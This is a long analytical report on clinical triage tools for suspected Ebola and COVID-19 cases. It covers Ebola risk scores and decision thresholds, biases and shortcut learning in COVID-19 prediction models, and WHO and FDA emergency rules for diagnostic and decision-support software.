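A nurse first checks for four priority signs: contact with a known Ebola patient, bleeding from an injection site, bleeding gums, and contact with an informal healer, such as a traditional healer or private nurse. Any one of them puts the patient in the high-risk group. Contact with healers was only weakly linked to infection in the data, but the researchers included it because outbreak investigators had often traced large clusters to healers.

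The nurse then adds up a score from 13 other signs and exposures, each worth +1, 0 or −1. Some of the points depend on how long the patient has been ill. Diarrhoea, for example, counts as −1 in the first two days and +1 after that, and abdominal pain as −1 in the first two days and 0 after that. Weakness and having recently attended a funeral count as +1 at either stage, and a headache as −1. Patients without a priority sign are at low risk if they score below 0, intermediate risk from 0 to 2, and high risk at 3 or above.

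The researchers tested the algorithm on 14,346 later suspected cases, of whom 319 (2.2%) were infected. The score alone had an AUC of 0.68, which is low by most developers' standards. Its accuracy at each cut-off was as follows.

| Score at or above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Infected among flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| −1 | 97.5% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 1.1 |
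| 0 | 88.1% | 33.0% | 2.9% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 55.1% | 70.4% | 4.1% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 89.9% | 6.4% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 13.8% | 97.7% | 11.9% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 99.6% | 27.4% | 16.6 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 100% | 36.4% | 25.1 |

No cut-off comes close to a standard such as 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity. At 88.1% sensitivity, specificity is only 33%. The negative predictive value is about 98% or higher at every cut-off, but a high value is expected when 97.8% of all suspects are uninfected.

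The priority signs help much more. Adding them increases the share of infected patients who are placed in the high-risk group from 13.8% to 56.7%, while the share of that group who are infected hardly changes. The table below shows all three groups with the priority signs included. The last column applies the same likelihood ratios to a prevalence of 20%.

| Risk group | Patients | Infected | Share infected | Share infected at 20% prevalence |
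|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,322 | 28 | 0.65% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 8,429 | 110 | 1.3% | 13% |
| High | 1,595 | 181 | 11.3% | 58% |

The case for using the algorithm is strongest when staff only have to decide whom to test first. The high-risk group contains 11% of suspects and 57% of the infected. If a laboratory could test only one in nine suspects on a given day, testing this group first would find about five times as many infected people as testing at random. This is an improvement whatever ratio of harms one uses, provided the others still get a test later.

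Whom to isolate depends on the threshold, the probability of infection above which isolation is considered worthwhile. Ardiet and colleagues chose their cut-offs to keep missed cases rare and the groups a practical size, but did not state how they weighed missed cases against false alarms. With a threshold of 1%, staff would isolate the high-risk and intermediate groups but not the low-risk group, which is 30% of suspects. With a threshold of 5%, they would isolate only the high-risk group, leaving out 138 of the 319 infected patients. At 20% prevalence, Ardiet and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the low-risk group would be infected, so staff using either threshold should isolate everyone, and the algorithm would not affect their decisions. The algorithm had not yet been tested prospectively in a place with so much Ebola.

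They suggest keeping low-risk patients in lighter isolation, with daily re-examination and tests for other diseases, until a laboratory result or a clinical assessment rules out Ebola. A missed case then does less harm, because somebody sees the patient again the next day.

### Patients who come early

The algorithm is less sensitive for patients who arrive within two days of falling ill. Ardiet and colleagues describe the difference as slight, but their infection rates at each score suggest a larger gap at the lower cut-off. About 29% of infected early arrivals scored below 0, compared with about 4% of infected patients who came later. Outbreak teams most want to find early arrivals because they have had the least time to infect others.

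The priority signs only partly make up for this. After the researchers added them, 28 infected patients remained in the low-risk group, and most had come early. Roughly 23 of the 28 records lacked information on at least one priority sign. Staff could probably have caught some of these patients by asking more carefully about exposure.

Contact with a known patient is by far the most useful of the four signs. Among the 11,500 test patients whose contact history was known, 13.4% of those with contact were infected, compared with 0.6% of the rest. But contact is hard to establish. Ardiet and colleagues found that investigation teams knew the chains of transmission but staff at ordinary clinics often did not, and that patients reported their exposures only if they understood how Ebola spreads and trusted the reasons for the control measures. In the 2026 outbreak, where about 80% of new patients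 in July were not on any contact list, the algorithm would probably have depended much more on the weaker symptom score.

The researchers also tried the algorithm in clinics during two outbreaks in 2020. Health workers had four hours of training, followed by at least three supervisory visits. They computed the score correctly in 95% of 2,695 assessments, so the tool is simple enough to use. Only eight patients turned out to have Ebola, of whom five were in the high-risk group, three in the intermediate and none in the low-risk. But finding none among eight is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 37%, and the study was meant to continue until it had 65 infected patients.

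In these studies, the algorithm's risk group did not change whom staff isolated or tested. That was the right design for measuring accuracy, because every patient went through the same procedures. But it means the studies can't show whether decisions improve when staff act on the algorithm, which this view depends on.

### A model that prefers the less sensitive rule

In 2023, Tshomba and colleagues modelled the decision whether to isolate a patient, assigning a number to each outcome. Their model compares eight ways of screening suspected cases, most of which use the extended clinical prediction score that the team had developed in Butembo the year before.

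That score assigns points for eight signs and exposures. The points are the logarithms of adjusted likelihood ratios, rounded to whole numbers, so adding them is roughly equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios. Contact with an Ebola patient multiplies the odds by 5.04 and adds 2 points, while no reported contact multiplies them by 0.41 and subtracts 1. Bleeding gums add 4. The AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for a version without contact history. The researchers measured both on the same patients they used to build the scores.

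The model includes three ways to use the score. The simplest is a low cut-off, with 98% sensitivity and 37% specificity. Under the other two, staff release anyone who reports no exposure. Under the "joint" rule, they isolate exposed patients whose predicted probability of Ebola is above 5%. Under the "conditional" rule, they also isolate everyone with a high-risk exposure, such as having nursed an Ebola patient, whatever the predicted probability.

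By that description, the conditional rule isolates everyone the joint rule does and some others, so it should be at least as sensitive. But the model gives a sensitivity of 65.4% for the conditional rule and 80.0% for the joint one, so either the description or the figures must be wrong. The share of infected patients in Butembo who reported any contact was also 65.4%, so the figures may belong to a simpler rule that isolates people with a known contact. Relying on a predicted 5% is another weakness, because the extended score was poorly calibrated even on its own data.

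Tshomba and colleagues assign +1 to every correct decision, whether isolating an infected patient or releasing an uninfected one. They assign −0.077 to isolating an uninfected patient, to represent the risk of catching Ebola in the ward. Releasing an infected patient scores −2.49, based on an estimate that one Ebola patient infects about 2.49 others in a population without immunity.

With these four numbers, isolating a patient gives a better expected score in the model only if the chance of Ebola is above about 24%. Isolating an infected patient instead of missing them raises the score from −2.49 to +1, a gain of 3.49. Isolating an uninfected patient lowers it from +1 to −0.077, a loss of 1.077. The threshold is therefore 1.077/(1.077 + 3.49).

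The model assumes a prevalence of 6.2%. The next table shows what would happen to 1,000 suspected cases, 62 of them infected, under the rules that don't involve a rapid test. The first and last rows are simple alternatives that the researchers did not include. The last column uses the same accuracy figures to give the range of thresholds at which each rule has the highest net benefit.

| Rule | Infected missed | Uninfected isolated | Average score | Best when the threshold is |
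|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate nobody | 62 | 0 | 0.78 | above 25% |
| Conditional rule | 21 | 121 | 0.80 | 16% to 25% |
| Joint rule | 12 | 170 | 0.77 | 2.6% to 16% |
| Extended score, low cut-off | 1 | 591 | 0.36 | 0.4% to 2.6% |
| WHO case definition | 11 | 603 | 0.31 | never |
| Isolate everybody | 0 | 938 | −0.01 | below 0.4% |

The rule that misses 21 of 62 infected people scores more than twice as high as the one that misses a single person. It also costs less, at $89 per suspect compared with $250, because each isolated suspect costs $342 in care, protective equipment and staff time. Isolating nobody scores 0.78, almost as high as the conditional rule and far higher than the WHO definition. It is hard to imagine an Ebola response team accepting that, which is a good reason to suspect that the values are wrong.

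The highest-scoring strategy in the study (0.86) adds a rapid antigen test for everyone the conditional rule would release. If the test's errors are independent of the rule's, the combination finds about 96% of infected people and wrongly isolates 13% of the others. This design is sensible wherever a suitable test exists, but Médecins Sans Frontières judged the available tests for Bundibugyo too weak.

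The WHO definition scored very low partly because its accuracy was measured on different patients. Tshomba and colleagues took that accuracy from the review by Caleo's group, which covered mostly West African patients, but the prediction score's accuracy came from Butembo. With the Butembo figures for the definition, 61.6% and 76.4%, its score would rise from 0.31 to about 0.68. A tool can easily seem to beat the alternative when the two were measured on different populations, and Van Calster and colleagues warn against such comparisons.

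### How bad a missed case would have to be

Per 1,000 suspected cases, moving from the conditional rule to the low cut-off finds 20 more infected people and isolates 470 more uninfected people. About 4.1% of the extra people in isolation are infected, so the change is worthwhile only if the threshold for isolation is below 4.1%. For that to be true, a missed case would have to score about −24 in the model instead of −2.49. The researchers checked how their ranking responded to changes in prevalence, test accuracy and outcome scores. But they varied the score for a missed case only from −2.38 to −2.60, which was too narrow a range to show how much the ranking depends on it.

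The value could reach −24 if later infections are counted. The −2.49 includes only the people whom the missed patient infects directly. If each of them infects 2.49 others, and those do the same, the total over three generations is 2.49 + 6.20 + 15.44, or about 24. This assumes that nobody interrupts the chain, which is too pessimistic where contact tracing works. The calculation also leaves out onward infections from people who catch Ebola in the isolation ward. If they infected others in the same way, the threshold would be about 6.5%. The conditional rule would still do better than the low cut-off, but the joint rule would do better than both.

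A more basic oddity is that the scoring treats failing to release an uninfected person as about as bad as one new Ebola infection, because releasing that person scores +1. It also gives almost no weight to the care a missed patient loses. With these values, a rule that isolates few people is bound to score well when 94% of suspects are uninfected.

A year earlier, in 2022, Tshomba and colleagues in the same research group had used much lower thresholds, reporting a net benefit for the extended score of 0.041 at 5% and 0.033 at 10%. At 5%, one correct isolation is worth 19 wrongful ones, compared with about three at the 24% implied by the later model. The joint rule would have had a higher net benefit than the conditional one at both of the earlier thresholds.

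Existing practice implies another value. During the 2018–2020 outbreak, response teams routinely isolated people with suspected infections, although only 2.2% of those in Ardiet's test data were infected. If the teams weighed the harms deliberately, they must have thought a missed case at least 44 times as bad as a wrongful isolation. But they may have simply followed the rules without weighing the harms.

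### Who should set the value

The method is sound because it makes people state how much harm they think a missed case does, which they can leave unstated when they use a fixed minimum for accuracy. But for Ebola isolation, the result depends so heavily on that judgment that whoever makes it largely decides which tool is rated best.

In the ovarian example, the same woman faces both harms, an unnecessary operation or an inadequate one, so it makes sense to ask her how she weighs them. In an Ebola outbreak, the harms fall on different people. A false alarm harms the patient, such as a man with malaria who spends three days in an isolation ward. If staff release someone with Ebola, that person loses early care, and family members, other patients and health workers risk infection. Neither the patient nor the nurse at the gate is well placed to weigh these harms alone.

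Tshomba and colleagues raise a similar problem about how much to pay for each correct classification. They point out that people far from the outbreak may value the benefit differently from patients and local health workers, and call for a consensus that takes account of local policy, ethics and participation. The same reasoning applies to the harms. *Development of a clinical prediction score for Ebola virus disease screening* (Yango, Tshomba and colleagues, 2024) describes clinicians having to use their best judgement to weigh the risk of infection in the treatment centre against the risk of further transmission. If clinicians weigh these risks differently, two people with the same symptoms may end up in different wards.

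Wrongful isolation can also harm people outside the ward. According to Ardiet and colleagues, isolating large numbers of uninfected people makes communities dissatisfied and less willing to follow the response's measures, which can increase transmission. A very low threshold may therefore cause some of the transmission it is meant to prevent if it keeps people with Ebola away from clinics. How often that happens is an empirical question, and affected communities probably know more about it than a ministry does.

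The most defensible approach would be for the health authority leading the response to set a range of thresholds with health workers and community representatives, and to publish it before choosing a tool. The authority would need separate ranges for full isolation and for lighter measures, and would have to revise them when wards fill up or contact tracing breaks down. If a tool beats every alternative across the range, as ADNEX did, people can disagree about the exact threshold and still use the tool. If the ranking changes within the range, as it does for the Ebola rules between 2% and 25%, more data on accuracy won't settle the choice.

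## The view that no tool should guide care before it is tested on new patients

A net-benefit calculation is reliable only if the sensitivity and specificity used in it are accurate. Researchers often measure these on the patients they used to build the tool, or on others from the same hospital, which can greatly overstate how well it will work on new patients. A cautious view is that staff should not act on a tool until it has been externally validated, meaning that somebody has measured its performance on patients from another place, time or outbreak. On a stricter view, there must also be a trial showing that patients do better when staff use the tool.

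People who hold this view worry that an untested tool may be worse than none, because staff who trust it may drop precautions they would otherwise take. Suppose the tool in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on its developers' data, relies on something unrelated to infection at a new treatment centre. It still flags 30% of patients there, but it flags the same share of infected and uninfected people. Among 1,000 suspected cases at 20% prevalence, it misses 140 of the 200 infected patients, while staff expect it to miss 20. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.033, compared with 0.111 for isolating everybody. The negative GeneXpert results in Bunia may have done harm in much the same way.

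### What reviewers found in the COVID-19 models

The main evidence for this view comes from COVID-19. In early 2020 PCR tests were scarce and slow, and researchers rushed to publish models to diagnose the disease or predict its course. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed these models and updated the review as new papers came out. They rated each model's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in a study make the model look better than it is. For this they used PROBAST, a standard set of questions about a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis.

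By 7 April 2020 Wynants and colleagues had found 66 models, and by 1 July, 232. They rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias. Their last update covers papers up to February 2021 and counts 731 new models or validations of existing ones. They rated only the 606 prognostic ones, and put 545 (90%) at high risk, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. The most common problem was too few patients, which affected 67%. In 56%, the researchers had evaluated performance incompletely or with unsuitable statistics, and in 48% they had handled missing data badly.

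A high risk of bias doesn't prove that a model is inaccurate, but the sounder studies suggest that development studies tend to overstate how well new models perform. The C index (the same as the AUC when the outcome is yes or no) ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in development studies at low risk of bias, and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations at low risk of bias. This gap is only a rough guide to the overstatement, because all 22 of those validations came from one study of 411 patients at a single UK centre and mostly concerned other models.

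Wynants and colleagues identified eight models as promising, none of which estimates whether a patient is infected. Four are versions of QCovid, which estimates the risk of hospital admission or death from COVID-19 in the general population. The PRIEST score predicts death or organ support in emergency-department patients. The other three (the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model, Carr's model and Xie's model) predict deterioration or death in people in hospital.

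The review's last assessment of diagnostic models dates from its July 2020 search. Wynants and colleagues called one of the 118 models promising. Jehi's group in the United States built it using data from 11,672 patients with suspected COVID-19, of whom 818 were infected, and it had an AUC of 0.84 in 2,295 patients at other centres. But its online calculator did not match the published equation, and the reviewers advised against using the calculator without further validation.

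Most of the diagnostic models used medical images, and these did no better in a separate review. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed models for chest X-rays and CT scans published up to October 2020. They excluded 258 of 319 relevant papers because the methods were too poorly documented to reproduce or failed other quality criteria. They judged none of the models in the remaining 61 fit for clinical use. In 47 of these papers, researchers tested the model only on data from the same source as the training data. Another 13 reported an external validation, but in one, the "external" dataset contained the images used for training.

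That mistake was easy to make because people had merged public image collections and republished them under new names, sometimes without noticing that one collection already contained another. Roberts and colleagues call these merged collections "Frankenstein datasets".

### X-ray models that learned where an image came from

A model can also pass an ordinary test by recognising something other than the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical X-ray model to see what it had learned. Like many research teams, they took all their images of COVID-19 patients from a public collection that drew on scientific papers and websites, and all their images of uninfected patients from a single US hospital. A model could therefore achieve a perfect AUC on this data by telling the two sources apart, without detecting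 any disease.

The model did very well on new images from the same two sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a model on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. That model also did badly on outside data.

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers mapped which parts of each image most affected the prediction. These included the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. When the researchers swapped these letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving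 the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, presumably because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

Models could still use shortcuts if the letters were cropped out. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which Maguolo's group removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) report in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest* that even an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can serve as shortcuts.

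DeGrave and colleagues also found that some shortcuts work at other hospitals, so a model that relies on them can still pass external validation. For example, radiographers usually X-ray very sick patients from the front, because those patients can't stand for the standard view from behind. A model that recognises the view could do well wherever COVID-19 patients are sicker than the other patients, and then fail on people who walk in with early symptoms. The most informative test is therefore on consecutive suspected cases at the point where staff would use the tool. Knowing what the tool relies on also helps, and this is much easier with a points score because anyone can read the items.

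### Four common faults in study design

Some research teams compared infected patients with people who would never have been triaged alongside them. Roberts and colleagues found that 16 of the 61 imaging papers took their comparison group from a set of X-rays of children aged one to five with pneumonia. In a study of 100 adults with COVID-19 and 100 of these children, a rule that flags anyone with an adult-sized chest would have 100% sensitivity and specificity. At a clinic where all the suspected cases are adults, it would flag everyone. The problem is less obvious in an early CT model that Wynants and colleagues list with an AUC of 0.996. Its developers measured that AUC on infected patients from China and uninfected people from the United States.

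Some prognostic studies left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose 100 people are admitted, and by the closing date 50 have gone home, 10 have died and 40 are still on the ward, 15 of whom will die later. The true death rate is 25%. Dropping the 40 leaves 10 deaths among 60 patients, or 17%, and a model fitted to these data will give most patients too low a risk. The error can also go the other way if deaths tend to happen sooner than recoveries. Wynants and colleagues found this fault in 12 of 107 prognostic models and attribute to it part of the variation in death rates between studies, which ranged from 1% to 52%.

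When a study has too few infected patients for the number of predictors, the model overfits, meaning it learns coincidences in the data. Suppose a study has 12 infected patients and records 40 yes-or-no findings that are unrelated to the disease, each present in half of all people. Each finding has about a 7% chance of appearing in at least 9 of the 12, so roughly three of the 40 will do so by luck. A model built on those three will look useful in this study but won't help identify infection in new patients. With 120 infected patients, a finding would have to appear in at least 90 to reach the same proportion, which would practically never happen by chance.

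The numbers in this example are realistic. One early model in the review by Wynants and colleagues used 11 blood measurements, had 12 infected patients in its development data, and had a reported AUC of 0.99. Roberts and colleagues wanted at least 20 patients with the outcome per predictor, or 220 for this model.

The last fault is to choose the cut-off on the same patients who are used to test the model. If a test set has 10 infected patients, a researcher can set the cut-off at the lowest score among them and report 100% sensitivity. But the next infected patient is as likely as any of those 10 to have the lowest score of the 11, so the expected miss rate is one in 11, or 9%. Roberts and colleagues found that most papers gave sensitivity and specificity on the test data without stating the cut-off, so readers couldn't tell whether it had been chosen on those data. They recommend choosing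 the cut-off on the development data, using clinical judgement about which errors matter most.

### Whether studies have improved

Researchers now have better checklists. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what a paper on a prediction model should report, whether the model uses traditional statistics or machine learning. PROBAST+AI (2025) updates the questions for judging risk of bias. But checklists seem to help readers find faults more than they help researchers avoid them. Earlier versions of both existed before the pandemic, and 90% of the prognostic models in the COVID-19 review were still at high risk of bias.

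Two papers published after the new checklists have some of the old faults. Ihenetu, Okoro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of frequentist, Bayesian, and machine learning models for predicting SARS-CoV-2*, studied 950 people with symptoms at a Nigerian hospital, 711 of whom tested positive. They predicted the PCR result from symptoms, travel, age, sex and an antibody test. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had an AUC of 0.728, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had one of 0.963. The researchers concluded that machine learning was more accurate.

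That conclusion is doubtful. To balance the infected and uninfected groups, the researchers created 472 artificial records of uninfected people by blending real ones. They then used cross-validation, repeatedly training a model on most of the data and testing it on the rest. Because they added the artificial records first, some of those in the test portion were probably near copies of records in the training portion. This can't fully explain the random forest's high AUC, which was already about 0.94 without the artificial records. The researchers may also have tested the model on people it was trained on.

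The published figures don't fit together either. At the cut-off used, the random forest missed 63.2% of infected people and wrongly flagged 7.3% of uninfected ones. If we pair each infected person with each uninfected person, the model ranks a pair wrongly whenever the infected person scores below the cut-off and the uninfected person scores above it. That happens in 0.632 × 0.073, or 4.6%, of pairs, so the AUC can't be higher than 0.954. The paper also reports an accuracy of 78.6%, but by its own counts the model classified 484 of 950 people correctly, which is 51%. Flagging everybody would have been right 75% of the time. Ihenetu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting and plan an external validation, which is the only way to find out how good the model is.

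The second paper, *Automated Detection of COVID-19 Using Machine Learning Analysis of White Blood Cell* (Hirosse, Backes and colleagues, 2026), used a more realistic comparison group. It compared 106 infected patients with 211 uninfected ones who had been in the same Brazilian hospital with respiratory symptoms. The model analyses the plots that a blood-counting machine prints. The researchers had 17 ways of describing the plots, which gives 131,072 possible combinations, and used a search algorithm to find a combination with high accuracy. They then reported that same accuracy, 89%, as the model's performance. The best single way of describing the plots had reached 85%, and some of the improvement is probably luck. They did not test the model at another hospital.

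Two papers can't represent a whole field. Both described their methods fairly openly, which is why readers can find the problems, and in that sense reporting may well have improved.

### What waiting costs

Waiting for validation can also lead to deaths, and an outbreak may end before a trial can start. The clinic study of Ardiet's Ebola algorithm, for example, was still far short of its target after two outbreaks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the test shortage that diagnostic models were meant to ease had largely passed before anyone had shown that the models worked. Wynants and colleagues stopped assessing these models because tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020.

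Whether to take the risk depends on how likely the tool is to work. In the earlier example, with 20% prevalence and a threshold of 10%, a tool that works as advertised gains the equivalent of 42 correct isolations per 1,000 suspected cases compared with isolating everybody, while a useless one loses 78. If those are the only two possibilities, using the tool untested is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above 78/(78 + 42), or 65%. Given the COVID-19 record, it's hard to be that confident about a new model.

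The argument for waiting is much weaker if staff use the tool only to decide whom to test first, because even a useless tool would probably be little worse than testing patients in order of arrival. The same applies when there are so few beds that staff would otherwise have to choose whom to isolate more or less at random.

Waiting for validation need not take long in a large epidemic. Wynants and colleagues use a common recommendation to validate a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome. That would take about 4,500 suspected cases at the 2.2% prevalence in Ardiet's data, but just over 300 at 32.1%, the share of samples that were positive in Ituri. The 2026 Ebola outbreak had more than 100 confirmed cases within two weeks of the first positive tests, so a research team that was ready to record every suspected case could probably have tested a tool within weeks. In practice, much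 of the delay comes from writing the protocol after the outbreak has begun.

### Preparing between outbreaks

The best way to limit delay is to do the slow work before an outbreak. Researchers can build a model from the records of some past outbreaks and test it on records from others. They can agree on which symptoms and exposures staff should record for every suspected case, including people who turn out to be uninfected, and set the cut-offs before they see any results. Ethics committees and regulators can approve a general protocol that needs only the details of the pathogen added later.

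Wynants and colleagues point out that updating an existing model takes less data than building a new one and usually gives more reliable predictions. The simplest update changes only the starting odds. Judging by the shares of positive samples, the odds of infection were about one-sixth as high in North Kivu as in Ituri. Staff in North Kivu using a model fitted in Ituri would therefore divide each patient's predicted odds by six. A predicted 40% chance of infection, or odds of 2 to 3, would become odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. This update requires estimating one number instead of a dozen, but it works only if the symptoms are equally informative in both places.

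Older tools can also perform as well as new ones. In the UK study of 411 patients, one of the two best predictors of deterioration was NEWS2, a general early-warning score that hospitals used before the pandemic. That study was unusual in testing many models on the same patients. Wynants and colleagues complain that researchers built hundreds of similar models during the pandemic but made very few such comparisons, and they call for countries to pool their data and validate models together. Roberts and colleagues prefer a shared database that experts check before release to immediately publishing data of uncertain quality.

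Preparation is harder for a new or rare pathogen. Most Ebola triage data come from the Zaire species, and Ardiet's algorithm relies partly on bleeding, which was uncommon in the first Bundibugyo patients. A tool prepared in advance would still need a quick test on the first hundred or so infected patients, and health authorities would have to decide what staff should do with it until then.

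## The view that tools may be used provisionally under emergency rules

Health authorities sometimes let people use a test, drug or vaccine before the evidence for it is complete. They do so when the disease is dangerous, nothing better is available and the product will probably do more good than harm. The permission is temporary, and the manufacturer usually has to keep collecting data. On this view, authorities can treat triage software the same way, letting staff use a promising tool early in an outbreak while somebody measures how well it works.

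One argument for provisional use is that researchers can test an Ebola triage tool on Ebola patients only during an outbreak, and Ardiet's clinic study was far short of its target after two outbreaks. Supporters can also point out that staff already isolate people based on a case definition, which needs no licence however inaccurate it is. But the comparison with tests and drugs only works if emergency rules cover software and manufacturers produce the data they promise.

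### WHO's emergency listing

WHO created its emergency procedure in response to the West African Ebola epidemic. The *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022) sets out the full rules, which apply to unlicensed products. A manufacturer applies by submitting data on the product's quality, safety and performance. The disease must be serious, and there should be no licensed product for it. The manufacturer must also commit to finishing the product's development and already have the remaining studies under way. Outside experts assess the data, and once there is an emergency, a second expert group advises WHO on whether to list the product.

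Emergency listing has a lower standard of evidence than an ordinary licence. According to WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure*, a summary for test manufacturers, the data must show a "reasonable likelihood" that a test performs acceptably and that its benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks and uncertainties. A listing generally lasts up to 12 months. WHO can extend it, or withdraw it early if new data change the balance of benefit and risk, if the manufacturer withholds information, or as soon as the emergency ends. A listing is advice to governments and UN buyers, and each country decides whether to allow the product.

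WHO declared the Bundibugyo outbreak an international emergency on 17 May 2026 and invited test manufacturers to apply less than two weeks later, according to New Vision's *WHO adds diagnostic test for Ebola Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO (2026) announced the first listing on 2 July, 46 days after the declaration. By 4 July the country had 1,561 confirmed cases. The listed test is a laboratory PCR that can tell all the disease-causing Ebola species apart, and WHO had listed two more PCR kits by late August, as Akande and colleagues report. The laboratory in Kinshasa had identified the outbreak in May, before any of these listings, with kits that were already on the market.

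In 2014–2016, WHO listed only seven of the 25 Ebola tests that manufacturers submitted, and later only three of 33 for Zika. Many applications contained poor data, and manufacturers lacked reference materials for checking their tests. Akande and colleagues think manufacturers were no better prepared in 2026. They want regulators to agree on requirements, and manufacturers to have their applications largely ready, before an outbreak.

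The procedure has three streams, for vaccines, medicines and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), but none for stand-alone software. A model that interprets a blood test, like the Brazilian one based on white blood cells, might qualify as part of a diagnostic, but a model that works from symptoms and exposure almost certainly would not. Many outbreak tools also lack a manufacturer to make the required commitments. Research groups built both Ardiet's algorithm and the Butembo scores, and such groups may lack both the quality-management system that WHO requires and the money to take a product through full approval.

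WHO could add a stream for software, but it would need data to test the software on. For a laboratory test, evaluators use stored samples known to be positive or negative. The equivalent for a triage model would be a set of patient records from past outbreaks that developers have never seen, held by an independent body that runs each model on them. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, already works with WHO on a joint platform for validating Bundibugyo tests, and this platform would be a good place to hold the records. Until this kind of independent testing exists, a health ministry that wants to use a triage model has to judge the evidence itself.

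### What the United States authorised during COVID-19

The United States has gone further with software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise products it has not approved after the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies doing so. According to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*, the agency must conclude that the disease is serious, that no adequate, approved alternative is available, that the product "may be effective", and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks.

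"May be effective" is a weak standard for some uses. In the earlier example, using an untested tool to decide whom to isolate was worthwhile only if it had at least a 65% chance of working, but a tool with a 30% chance also "may be effective". The FDA's separate requirement that benefits outweigh risks should exclude such a tool, but only if someone estimates that chance.

During the pandemic, FDA authorised three machine-learning devices that assess patients' risk or screen people for signs of infection.

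| Device | Authorised | Used on | Result | Evidence | New accuracy study required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEWICU | May 2020 | Adults in intensive care | Risk of respiratory failure or unstable circulation in the next 8 hours | Past patients' records, plus a usability study | No |
| COViage | September 2020 | Adults in hospital with confirmed COVID-19 | Risk of needing a ventilator or drugs to support the circulation during the stay | Past patients' records from three hospitals | No |
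| Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor | March 2021 | People over 5 with no symptoms | Red or green light for signs associated with COVID-19 | 467 people in a hospital study, 419 in a school study | Yes |

These devices are a precedent for authorising software in an emergency, but none of them sorts suspected cases while they wait for a test, which is the use that matters most in an Ebola outbreak. CLEWICU and COViage are prognostic, and COViage runs only after a positive PCR. The Tiger Tech device, an armband that reads the pulse with light sensors, is the closest to a diagnostic triage tool, but staff used it on people who seemed healthy.

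In its letter on CLEWICU, FDA (2020) barred any advertising that presented the product as safe or effective. The trade publication BioWorld still misdescribed it as assessing whether a patient had been infected, when FDA had authorised it only to predict deterioration.

The limits on the armband are harder to understand. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* stated that staff must not use it "to diagnose or exclude" infection. But according to the authorisation letter, FDA (2021), the instructions included a decision tree for using the coloured light to decide whether to let someone into a building. A school that admits a pupil after a green light is treating the pupil as uninfected, regardless of the label. A triage model for Ebola would have the same problem if staff sent low-scoring patients to a general ward, even if the developer never claimed that the model could rule out Ebola.

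The case that COViage was safe also had a weak point. The software calculates each patient's risk from seven routine items, such as age, heart rate and temperature. FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020) gives the risk of missing a deteriorating patient as low, because the software "does not deliver negative alerts". Yet the authorisation letter, FDA (2020), includes a sample report that labels a patient "Not High Risk". A busy doctor could easily find that reassuring, and the label would stay the same if the patient got worse, because the software calculates risk only once per hospital stay.

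FDA also found that COViage had no adequate alternative. According to the fact sheet, hospitals already used early-warning scores to spot deteriorating patients, but these did not count as adequate alternatives because they don't predict the same specific events. Yet one such score, NEWS2, was among the best predictors in the UK comparison of COVID-19 models. A developer can make almost any product appear to have no alternative by describing its purpose narrowly enough. For triage, regulators should instead ask whether the tool leads to better decisions than the case definition or an existing score.

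### Software that needs no permission

Some triage tools need neither approval nor emergency authorisation in the United States because, under an exemption Congress created in 2016, they do not count as medical devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors. Exempt software must also work from ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional check the reasons for its recommendation.

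By these criteria, X-ray software and the armband are devices. An app that adds up the points in Ardiet's algorithm would probably be exempt, because a nurse can see each item and what it contributes. A random forest that uses the same symptoms would probably not be exempt, because nobody can easily follow how its hundreds of decision trees produce a score.

In January 2026, FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation. But JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* notes that FDA removed its discussion of a high degree of automation and use in urgent decisions, two features that used to count against exemption. According to the National Law Review, FDA will probably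 still regulate software that gives time-critical directives or hides its logic. The disagreement matters for triage because nearly every triage decision is urgent. According to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, and the revision does not mention artificial intelligence by name.

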